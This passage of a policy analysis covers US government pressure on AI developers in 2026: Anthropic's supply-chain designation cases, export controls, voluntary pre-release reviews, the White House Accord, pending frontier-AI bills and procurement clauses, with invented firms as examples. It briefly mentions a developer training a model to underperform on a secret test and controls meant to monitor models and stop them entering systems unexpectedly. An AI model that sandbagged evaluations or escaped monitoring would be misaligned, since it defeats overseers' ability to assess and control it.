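The two decisions don't conflict on the statutes, because only § 3252 requires a risk from an adversary. The D.C. Circuit said that the California court could reasonably find that Anthropic had no bad motive. The Pentagon's exclusion therefore remains in force under § 4713, while the government-wide directive, the ban on all commercial activity and the § 3252 designation are unlawful.

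The constitutional rulings are much harder to reconcile. Lin found that Anthropic's public statements were a substantial reason for the government's actions, while the D.C. Circuit found that they had nothing to do with the exclusion. Both courts reviewed the same week of events and largely the same documents, but Lin was judging a broader set of measures, and it is easier to see punishment in a boycott of the whole company than in a decision about the Pentagon's own systems. That explains only part of the difference, because Lin held that the narrower § 3252 designation was retaliation too.

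Two D.C. Circuit rulings are also in some tension. On 18 August, in a case brought by the Chinese sensor maker Hesai, the court held that the Pentagon should have given the company notice and a chance to respond before listing it as a Chinese military company, because it couldn't presume that a response would have made no difference. Five weeks later, the panel in Anthropic's case decided that advance notice and a chance to respond would not have affected Hegseth's decision. Anthropic, an American company, therefore received less protection than Hesai, though Section 4713 expressly allows delayed notice in urgent cases, which may justify the different result.

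On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Its petition argues that the majority turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that covers every government contractor, ignored the statute's safeguards, departed from the court's due process decisions, and overlooked direct evidence of retaliation. Frazier (2026) similarly argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the panel relied on a dictionary when Congress's records point to a narrower purpose. Seventeen former national security officials supported the petition. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they wrote that the designation came before the reasons for it.

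The government opposed rehearing on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are not many to predict from, but a split panel and a reading that covers most software suppliers make this a natural case for the full court.

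### What the exclusion cost Anthropic

The largest loss figures are forecasts. Anthropic told the Northern District of California that if all the measures took effect, it would lose 50 to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other customers connected to the department, and that its losses in 2026 would be "multiple billions of dollars". The injunction then stopped most of the measures, so these figures describe what might have happened. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports that in October the company said the blacklisting had cost it billions in lost business. That is Anthropic's own estimate, and the company had an obvious reason to stress its losses.

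The documented losses are smaller. One partner with a contract worth several million dollars a year switched from Claude to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, so the designation was already affecting customers' non-military work. More than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic what the designation meant for them. The housing finance regulator, the Treasury, the State Department and others stopped using Claude within days.

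The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that the Pentagon cancelled its direct contracts with Anthropic, but the government told Lin that it had not terminated the company's federal contracts. The legal position was changing from month to month, so the two accounts may refer to different times or different contracts.

The government also pointed out that Anthropic's revenue and valuation rose sharply in the spring. Lin gave this little weight, because by then the injunction was protecting the company. The growth does suggest that a fast-growing developer with mostly commercial customers can survive an exclusion from defence work. A smaller company that earned half its income from the Pentagon would be much more vulnerable, and might accept any terms the department set.

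### What contractors have to certify

A designation binds a contractor indirectly, through a standard clause in federal contracts, FAR 52.204-30, which prohibits providing or using a banned product "as part of the performance of the contract". Agencies can also add the ban by modifying a contract. According to National Law Review, contractors across the defence industry have received requests, in varying forms, to certify that they don't use Anthropic's products.

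Signing such a certificate can be difficult. Suppose Halden Compute, the invented cloud company, rents chips to the defence department. Its engineers use Claude to write the software that schedules the department's jobs, its personnel office uses a payroll tool with Claude built in, and its civilian customers get help from a Claude chatbot. The scheduling software is almost certainly covered. The chatbot isn't, although Hegseth's post would have banned it. It is unclear whether the payroll tool is covered, because it pays the engineers who do the defence work but plays no other part in the contract.

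Halden might not know about the payroll tool, since software suppliers don't always disclose whose model they use. Halden's safest course would be to ask each supplier, certify only what it has checked, and limit the certificate to work under the contract. Some contractors may decide that it is cheaper to remove Claude everywhere. That would have much of the same effect as the boycott that Lin held unlawful, but no court can stop a company from choosing a different chatbot for its own convenience.

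Trade associations for technology contractors described the same problem in a brief that Lin quoted. Their members had already sold the government products containing Claude's work and had no clear guidance on what to do about it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* advises contractors to treat the ban, including its reporting and removal duties, as in force unless a court or the agency changes it.

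### A risk to national security, and essential to it

Lin agreed with Amodei that the Pentagon had contradicted itself in February by threatening both to exclude Anthropic as a risk and to compel it as essential. Lin treated this as evidence that the stated reason for the designation wasn't the real one.

The D.C. Circuit's reasoning suggests the best reply, which is that the more the military depends on a model, the more harm an unexpected refusal can do. If a model that summarises meetings declines one request in a thousand, someone can write the summary by hand, but the same refusal rate in a missile defence system could be disastrous. Thayer (2026), who filed a brief supporting the government, makes a similar case for the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier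 embedded in critical systems keeping control over lawful military uses.

This is a good reason for the Pentagon to look for another supplier, but it explains what the Pentagon did much less well. The department called the danger urgent enough to skip advance notice, yet it gave itself 180 days to remove Claude and required Anthropic to keep providing the service in the meantime. On 4 March, the day after the formal determination, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote that "we are very close here". By April, officials were discussing how to use Anthropic's new Mythos model, and the National Security Agency and NASA had reportedly begun deploying it.

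The government could say that a signed contract would have removed the risk. That would explain the email, and it fits the D.C. Circuit's finding that the department acted over a refused contract term, but it would also make the designation look much more like a way of getting the signature. In California, however, the government said it was worried that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract allowed. If that was the real concern, a signature wouldn't have helped, and there was little point in negotiating for one.

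At the D.C. Circuit hearing in May, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That is equally true of the models that replaced Claude. The government conceded in California that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other such model, which left its lack of trust in the company as its remaining concern.

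### Export controls as leverage

Export controls can put far more revenue at risk than exclusion from defence contracts, because they affect sales unrelated to the government. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require companies, including AI developers, to get a licence before sending controlled goods, software or technology abroad.

The simplest export control is one on model weights. If Tarn wants to run its model in a data centre in Singapore, it has to put a copy of the weights there, which is an export. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced a licence requirement for unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, but the statute that allowed it remains in force.

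Export controls can also apply inside the United States, because the rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country. If Commerce controlled the technology behind Tarn's newest model, Tarn might need licences for some of its researchers, who would have to stop work until the licences arrived. For a developer with many foreign staff, this could do more damage than losing customers.

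Export controls apply less clearly to foreign customers who use a model over the internet. These customers never receive the weights, and Commerce has traditionally treated access to software on an American server as a service, not an export. Developers can't rely on this too heavily, because in June 2026 Commerce made Anthropic cut off foreign nationals from its newest models, as the first section described.

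The Commerce Department can require an export licence for a particular product by writing to a single company, without publishing a general rule. It did so in April 2025 with the chip maker Nvidia over the H20, a chip designed for China, and Nvidia recorded a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments. That August, Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for licences. No law required the companies to share that revenue, but they couldn't make the sales without the government's permission.

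Michael warned in October 2026 that he would use export controls against uncooperative AI companies, The Information reported. The Pentagon helps review licence applications, but Commerce makes the rules and issues the letters, so Michael was threatening to use a power that belongs to another department. The June restriction made the warning believable, but by early December the warning did not appear to have led to any new control on a US developer.

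A developer would find an export control harder to challenge than an exclusion. The 2018 Act exempts Commerce's decisions from the ordinary administrative law that Lin applied to the § 3252 designation, so Tarn couldn't simply argue that the decision was arbitrary. It could still bring a constitutional claim. If officials had openly said they wanted to punish Tarn for its public statements, Lin's reasoning on retaliation would help Tarn. If they wanted to punish it for refusing a contract, they would cite the D.C. Circuit's view that acting on such a refusal isn't retaliation for speech.

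Tarn would have a good answer to that. The D.C. Circuit was considering the government as a customer, which may refuse to buy from a supplier whose terms it dislikes, but a government that restricts Tarn's sales to a bank in Frankfurt is acting as a regulator. Lin drew the same distinction in refusing to treat the boycott of Anthropic as an ordinary contract decision. The 2018 Act also states that the government should use export controls only to the extent necessary for national security and foreign policy purposes, such as keeping military capabilities from other countries. A control that Commerce would lift as soon as Tarn signed a Pentagon contract would be hard to justify on those grounds, though a judge might never see the evidence linking the two.

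## Voluntary reviews of frontier models, and bills to make them binding

On 2 June 2026, President Trump invited developers to submit frontier models for a voluntary review before release. Ten days later, Commerce restricted Anthropic's newest models. Developers can still decline the review, but they now know that the government can restrict a model it is worried about.

### What Executive Order 14409 asks for

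Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. Under Section 3, a group of agencies must develop classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model meets that threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the director of CISA.

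Under the 2026 order, only cyber capability counts, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside it. Biden's Executive Order 14110 used published amounts of training compute as its threshold, so a developer could check its own records, whereas under the 2026 order it has to ask whether its model qualifies. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know the answer in advance, and that classified criteria don't go through the public comment that usually accompanies federal standards. Secrecy has some justification, since a published test would show adversaries which abilities the NSA fears, and a developer could train its model to do badly on it.

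The agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers. Developers can use it to ask whether a model in development is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" who get the model early.

Those 30 days come before the release to trusted partners. If Tarn Labs, the invented developer, wants its partners to have a new model on 1 March 2027, it would give the government access on 30 January. If the partners then test the model for two weeks, the public gets it on 15 March, 44 days after the government did. The order sets no limit on the partner stage, so a developer racing a rival could lose more time at that stage than in the government's review.

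The order requires protections for confidentiality and intellectual property but doesn't define access. NSA staff might send the model questions over a secure connection while Tarn keeps the weights, or they might want a copy of the weights. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that federal systems could become a target if sensitive details about models are collected in them.

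Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This protects developers less than it seems to. The clause limits only section 3, so it didn't stop Commerce from using export control law, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers. The order also creates no right that a company can enforce in court, so Tarn couldn't sue under section 3(c) if the NSA asked it to wait another month. However, the NSA couldn't use the order to make Tarn wait, because the order doesn't rely on a specific statute that gives the government power over a release.

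### The unpublished framework

The agencies reportedly finished the framework by the August deadline, but the administration did not publish it. The White House was in advanced talks with the leading developers at the beginning of July, and by 27 July it had shown them a draft and was collecting their comments (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The largest companies therefore had a good idea of terms that their customers and smaller competitors could only guess at.

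Five Democratic senators asked the administration on 3 August for an unclassified explanation of the framework. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*, they warned that a "black-box" process could push customers towards Chinese models, which US officials cannot switch off because their weights are public. The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what outsiders didn't know, including which models it covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing a model with foreign governments.

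Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress argued in August, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, that the scheme is voluntary in name only. His argument starts from the two June events described in the first section, Commerce's restriction on Anthropic and OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6. The restriction took Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models out of public use entirely, presumably because the company couldn't check every user's nationality. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch by OpenAI.

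Conner doesn't think any one of these steps creates a licensing system, but together they let the president decide, without a law from Congress, what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. Conner imagines the administration secretly naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the Democrats. There is no evidence that this has happened, but under an unpublished framework it would be hard to find out.

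The think tank accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and it wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with compulsory disclosure and access to the courts.

Conner's description also has support on the right. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" on the day of OpenAI's limited launch. Still, the best evidence for it comes from two companies in a single month, and the administration lifted the controls on Anthropic's models around the beginning of July. A true licensing system would require every developer to get approval for every covered model.

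### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

In September the administration put more of the responsibility on the companies themselves. On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (Trump had just ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's note, describes four layers of control:

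- internal controls that monitor models during training and use, for dangers such as chemical threats and attempts to break into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and fixes them if they don't;
- an independent external auditor;
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from the team and the auditor.

None of these layers gives the government a role in testing models, so the Accord adds to the June review without replacing it. The Accord is voluntary, though it says that turning its measures into law may make sense "over time". Trump called the standards "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

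Trump announced that task force on 4 October. Its main leader is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. He leads it with Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael of the Pentagon. The task force has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

Some of these leaders can do companies a good deal of harm in their other jobs, so a developer may feel pressure to agree to even a friendly request from the task force. Michael made the export-control threat described in the previous section. Ferguson's commission enforces antitrust law, and the Accord commits six companies, several of them direct competitors, to meet regularly and set standards. Crowell & Moring notes that private plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow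 AI development.

Officials met all six signatories on 3 December and agreed on some deadlines, according to a Reuters report published by CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for controls that keep models from getting into systems unexpectedly. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls and will "aim to" have their board committees review compliance.

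The order of these steps is a little odd because companies must hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. An auditor who starts in early January may have to judge the controls against whatever the company has written so far. The companies also choose and pay the auditors. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) quotes Nat Purser, whose institute wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers, as saying that models become harder to oversee as they grow more powerful. Even a conscientious auditor might therefore miss something important.

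### A request to pause research

The government's dealings with OpenAI and Anthropic over cryptography show how a request works when no order has followed. The companies had independently found weaknesses in cryptographic protocols using unreleased AI models and reported them to the government. On 2 December the NSA announced that AI companies' discoveries affected the security of some encryption systems. It called this a "significant threat", but WSOC-TV's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems* reports that the NSA and two other agencies said in a second statement that they saw no immediate and widespread threat yet.

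AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the NSA had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. A summary of heise's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* describes a request to limit such research to tightly defined teams that coordinate with the agency. Both accounts could be right if the NSA wanted a general pause with an exception for those teams. The agency did not immediately respond to AFP's questions.

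In their joint statement of 5 December, the companies did not announce a pause. They argued that "Slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries", which AFP took as apparent confirmation that the work was continuing. They had nevertheless done much of what a security agency would want, including consulting the government on what to disclose and when. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic uncover encryption weaknesses in cryptography using unreleased AI* adds that they restricted internal access to the findings and withheld their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used encryption.

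It is hard to know how much of this the request achieved. A company that discovers a flaw in common encryption has its own reasons to keep the details quiet, since its systems may depend on the same protocols. OpenAI and Anthropic moved the replacement of their own encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027.

The NSA would also have had trouble forcing them to stop. The Defense Production Act's priority power can make a company do work, but it isn't designed to make one stop. An export control could keep foreign employees from seeing the findings, but their American colleagues could continue the work. A ban on publishing the results would face the free speech argument from *Bernstein*, the 1990s case about encryption software. OpenAI was in a weaker position in June because it wanted to release a product.

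### When a voluntary review becomes compulsory

There seems to be no public example of the government punishing a developer for declining a review. Such an example would be the strongest support for Conner's case. The June restriction on Anthropic followed fears about what its models could do, and the framework didn't exist yet, so the company can't have refused to join it. But the restriction showed that the government can take a frontier model off the market within days, and Michael tied such controls to cooperation in his warning. That threat could affect a developer's decision about joining the framework even if it isn't part of the framework.

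The lack of published terms makes refusal riskier. If Tarn knew that the NSA would test for three specific abilities and answer in 30 days, it could decide whether the review was worth the delay. Without those terms, it can't tell whether releasing on day 31 would be acceptable or look like defiance, and its lawyers will probably advise it to wait for a clear yes. Ropes & Gray also expects pressure from customers and investors, who may see a company as careless if it stays out once most developers take part.

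There is also no obvious way to appeal. A court can review an order, but an informal request to delay may give it nothing to review, and a company that agreed to the delay will struggle to argue that the government forced it. A formal export control would be almost as hard to challenge, as the previous section explained. Tarn could complain privately to the White House, but the White House may have made the request.

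The evidence suggests that a leading developer can't safely ignore a request to delay a release, whatever section 3(c) states. It doesn't support the same conclusion about research inside the company. OpenAI and Anthropic appear to have declined part of the NSA's request, and no penalty had followed by 5 December, although it was far too early to rule one out.

### What the bills would require

Congress could replace this arrangement with published duties and deadlines. The closest match to the June order is the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before releasing them or substantially changing them. The review would take 30 days, could be extended once by another 30, and would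 cover cyberattacks and biological, chemical and radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before release, but they could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. Tarn would then know from the first day that it would wait at most 60 days, which it can't know now.

Four other proposals differ more from the order.

| Proposal | What brings a developer or model under it | What the developer must do | Who can block a model |
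|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026 | The developer's revenue and resources, including research spending | Publish information, plan for severe risks, report incidents, accept independent review | The commerce secretary, if there is an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| MONITOR Act | The planned release of an advanced model | Get approval before release, with independent verification | A new regulator in the Commerce Department |
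| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Deployment of a frontier model, including inside the company | Admit government evaluators, meet federal safety standards | The commerce secretary |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill of 2025 | Training with more than 10²⁶ operations | Join an Energy Department testing programme and hand over information on request | Nobody on test results alone, but a developer that doesn't take part can't deploy the model |

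The trigger a bill uses determines which developers escape its requirements. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan tied the FRONTIER Act to company size, which Obernolte's office praised for sparing smaller innovators. But a small developer with an unusually dangerous model might escape the strictest duties. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal chose training compute, which is easy to measure but becomes a weaker indicator of danger as developers learn to get more from each operation. A capability test like the NSA's is meant to measure the danger itself, but someone has to run it before anybody knows whether the law applies.

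The FRONTIER Act would rely mostly on independent organisations, licensed by a new under secretary of commerce, to assess developers. *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (WLRN, 2026) reports that the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development in an emergency, with civil or criminal penalties for disobedience. Trahan has since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the new version as the least prescriptive of the three main proposals of December 2026, because it sets no binding federal safety standards. The revised bill also leaves stronger state laws in place.

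Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system. Schiff argues in MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* that voluntary safeguards can't last because a company that slows down for safety falls behind those that don't. Hashim and colleagues say the Act would in effect formalise what the administration already does. They are right about the need for approval, but a statutory licence would give a rejected developer a formal decision to challenge.

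The draft SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models even before internal use. A law triggered by release would have come too late for cases such as the cryptography research, in which companies made the discoveries with models they had never released. The draft would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI testing, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep humans overseeing the work. Hashim and colleagues think these requirements could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

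The draft's timetable is a weakness. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the draft became law, but most of the other measures would start 18 months later. If Congress passed it in March 2027, the evaluators might not start work until September 2028. Until then, the government could use its strongest power, halting a model, without most of the testing that should inform that decision.

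The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, formally the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would require developers to give the Energy Department materials such as model weights and training data on request. A company that broke the rules would owe at least $1 million a day, compared with the DPA's maximum fine of $10,000. The department would also have to draw up options for handling superintelligence, including nationalisation, so the bill links testing to the takeovers described earlier.

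### Where the bills stand

None of these proposals was law on 5 December 2026. The original FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in July. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December, but by then Trahan was promoting the revised version without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. The MONITOR Act was only days old, and the SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill in September 2025, but Hashim and colleagues don't include it among the three serious frontier bills now under discussion. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 expires, and its sponsors must reintroduce it.

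Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame et al., 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Even with every Democrat in favour, overriding a Trump veto would take about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. So far the SAFE AI Act draft has one Republican backer, Maloy.

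## Extending the terms to competing developers

A licensing law would bind every developer it covers on the same day. Without one, the US government has mostly dealt with one company at a time. It can still extend one company's terms to rivals by writing them into a standard contract clause, offering matching deals, setting a rule for a whole class of developers, sponsoring an agreement among competitors, or pooling their chips.

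### Three developers and one demand

Suppose three invented developers own their data centres. Larch has 100,000 accelerators, Medlar has 60,000 and Sorrel has 40,000. The government needs 600,000 accelerator-hours a day, the output of 25,000 chips running around the clock. Together the companies can produce 4.8 million hours a day (200,000 × 24), so the government needs an eighth of the total:

600,000 ÷ 4,800,000 = 12.5%

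The share that each company gives up depends on how officials divide the order.

| | Larch | Medlar | Sorrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily capacity in accelerator-hours | 2,400,000 | 1,440,000 | 960,000 |
| Order shared in proportion to capacity | 300,000 (12.5%) | 180,000 (12.5%) | 120,000 (12.5%) |
| Order split into equal amounts | 200,000 (8.3%) | 200,000 (13.9%) | 200,000 (20.8%) |
| Whole order placed on this company | 600,000 (25%) | 600,000 (41.7%) | 600,000 (62.5%) |

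Suppose Sorrel is about to start a 60-day training run that would occupy its whole cluster. If the companies share the order in proportion, the run takes about 69 days. If Sorrel has to fill the order alone, the run takes 160 days, and Larch and Medlar have more than three extra months to release something better. The government would pay Sorrel for the computing hours, but probably wouldn't compensate it for the delay.

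Officials could easily choose Sorrel without meaning to harm it. It might be the only one of the three with a defence contract, or the only one that has rented out chip time and so can't refuse by saying its cluster is for its own use.

### A clause in every contract

The Pentagon's "any lawful use" policy comes from an AI strategy memorandum issued in January 2026. Defense One (2026) reported that the memorandum directs the under secretary for research and engineering to put standard "any lawful use" language into any contract through which the department buys AI services. The memorandum set a 180-day deadline, which passed in early July.

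A standard clause is the quickest way to extend the terms to competitors. The department needs no statute or finding, because it is a customer choosing what to buy. It drafts the clause once, and contracting officers put it into new contracts and ask existing suppliers to accept it as an amendment. A supplier that refuses loses the business. Larch and Sorrel would get the same clause, whatever their size.

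But the clause affects only companies that want to sell to the department. It also permits every use that the law hasn't prohibited, including the purchase of Americans' location records, which worried Amodei. *Governance as a "Blocker"*, a legal commentary on the strategy, argues that the language shifts responsibility for managing risk from the supplier to the government. Yet the same strategy makes checks easier to skip, because it treats testing and evaluation as possible "blockers" that a new Barrier Removal Board can waive.

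President Trump hardened the policy on 5 June with a memorandum on AI in the military and intelligence agencies, known as NSPM-11. According to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), agencies must end their contracts with any AI company that insists on usage limits, "for default or for convenience". When the government terminates for convenience, nobody is at fault and the supplier is generally paid for the work it has done. Termination for default is worse for the supplier, which is treated as having broken the contract and can owe the government the extra cost of buying elsewhere.

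The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates standing contracts that many agencies buy through, has been moving in the opposite direction. Its first draft of an AI clause, dated 6 March, was at least as demanding as the Pentagon's policy. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* explains that the draft would have required suppliers to grant an "irrevocable, royalty-free" licence to use their systems for any lawful government purpose, and would have overridden conflicting commercial terms. Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) adds that the draft would have barred systems from refusing to produce an output because of the supplier's "discretionary policies".

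The March draft would also have affected developers with no government contract of their own. Baker Botts gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have had to certify that the developer of the model behind its tool complied with the whole clause, even though it had bought access to the model on click-through terms it couldn't negotiate. Its only options would have been to hope the developer changed its terms or to look for another model.

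GSA planned to add the clause to its standing contracts in March or April, but GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* reports that it postponed the clause to a later update after companies asked for more time to comment. On 17 June it proposed a new version, which Venable (2026) describes as covering government data in large language models. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that this version pulls back from the sweeping licence, replaces a ban on foreign AI components with a preference for American models, and would require GSA to give a supplier written notice and a chance to fix a problem before terminating the contract for cause. The June version was open for comment and binds nobody unless GSA makes it final.

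A developer could therefore face quite different terms from different parts of the government. If GSA adopted its June text, Medlar might be able to keep its usage policy when selling to Veterans Affairs but might lose an Army contract over it.

### Deals that match a rival's

OpenAI reached an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified systems on 27 February, the day Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes the main contract language, which lets the department use OpenAI's AI "for all lawful purposes". But OpenAI says it has three red lines, which are mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and automating high-stakes decisions such as "social credit" scores. The first two are roughly the limits that the Pentagon had refused to accept from Anthropic.

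The surveillance limit is the strongest in the contract. The original text ruled out only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, so monitoring with a few constraints was still possible. On 2 March the parties added that nobody may intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including by buying commercial data about them. The ban on buying data goes further than the law, which allows the government to buy it. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" could still allow analysts to use information about Americans that they collect while looking for someone else. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement.

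The contract's limit on weapons is weaker. It stops the system from directing such weapons on its own only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". OpenAI argues that the contract refers to the rules as they exist today, so later changes wouldn't loosen it. That reading fits the sentence on testing, which cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons by its 2023 date. It fits the sentence on human control less well, because that sentence gives no date. The difference could soon matter, because Crowell & Moring expected in June that the Pentagon would update the directive.

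OpenAI relies more on how it delivers the model than on the contract's wording. The model runs only in the cloud, not on drones or other devices in the field. OpenAI controls the filters and monitoring software, and OpenAI staff with security clearances help oversee the model's use. Running in the cloud makes it harder to put the model inside a weapon that must work offline, but a weapon with a reliable connection could in principle receive instructions from a data centre.

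These technical controls give OpenAI more power over a deployed model than Anthropic's witnesses said their company had over Claude on military systems. The D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's exclusion partly because the company could shape Claude's refusals through training. By that reasoning, the Pentagon could also designate OpenAI if it had a dispute with the company.

OpenAI asked the government to offer the same terms to every AI company, and specifically to try to resolve its dispute with Anthropic. It also told officials that Anthropic should not be designated a supply-chain risk. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department to deploy its AI models* quotes Jeremy Lewin, a State Department official, as saying that OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI had both accepted the "compromise that Anthropic was offered, and rejected". Lewin described the compromise as a contract that refers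 to existing legal authorities and includes agreed safety mechanisms.

Lewin may be right about the general approach, but Anthropic can't have rejected all of OpenAI's final deal in February, because OpenAI got the language on purchased data three days after Trump's ban. That language addresses one of Amodei's main objections. Lewin's statement also doesn't show that xAI kept the same limits as OpenAI, since two contracts can follow the same approach but differ in their details.

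Much less is clear about Google. In 2025, the Pentagon made agreements worth up to $200 million each with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Those agreements came before the "any lawful use" policy, so they don't show which limits Google kept afterwards.

Matching deals can be ready in days and let each company bargain for protections that suit its product. But the government can use one company's acceptance against the next. If all three invented developers refuse to allow surveillance, the defence department has to accept the limit or do without a model. Each developer, however, has a reason to give in before the others do. Once Sorrel drops the limit, it can win the whole contract, and Larch and Medlar have to decide whether keeping the limit is worth the lost revenue.

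Agreeing to hold out together could expose the developers to antitrust risk. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the US Supreme Court held that a group of lawyers had broken antitrust law by jointly refusing to represent poor defendants until the local government raised the lawyers' fees. A joint refusal over surveillance would be easier to defend because it isn't about price, but a careful lawyer would still advise against it. It is much safer for one company to ask the customer to offer everyone the same terms, as OpenAI did.

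A company that refuses can also gain customers elsewhere. Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* reports that in the days after OpenAI announced its deal, people uninstalled ChatGPT at a rate nearly 300% higher than before, and Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States for a while. Downloads don't necessarily bring in revenue, though, and most of these people probably weren't paying much. A developer that sells only to governments and large contractors couldn't count on such a reaction.

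### Rules for a class of developers

A rule for a class of developers can avoid this bargaining because it applies to every developer above a threshold, whether or not they sell to the government. Lawmakers have to define the class, set the threshold, attach duties to it, and assign someone to check who qualifies. They usually base the threshold on training compute, capability or revenue, and these measures differ in how they treat small, foreign and open-weight developers.

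| Threshold | Small developers | Foreign developers | Open-weight developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Mostly exempt, even if they train efficiently | Covered on paper, but officials can't easily check records abroad | The original developer is covered; companies that adapt its model are usually exempt |
| Capability | Covered if their model is good enough | Officials can test any model they can get access to | Easy to test, but a test after publication comes too late to contain the weights |
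| Revenue | Exempt until they grow | Depends on whether worldwide sales count | Often exempt, because they give the model away |

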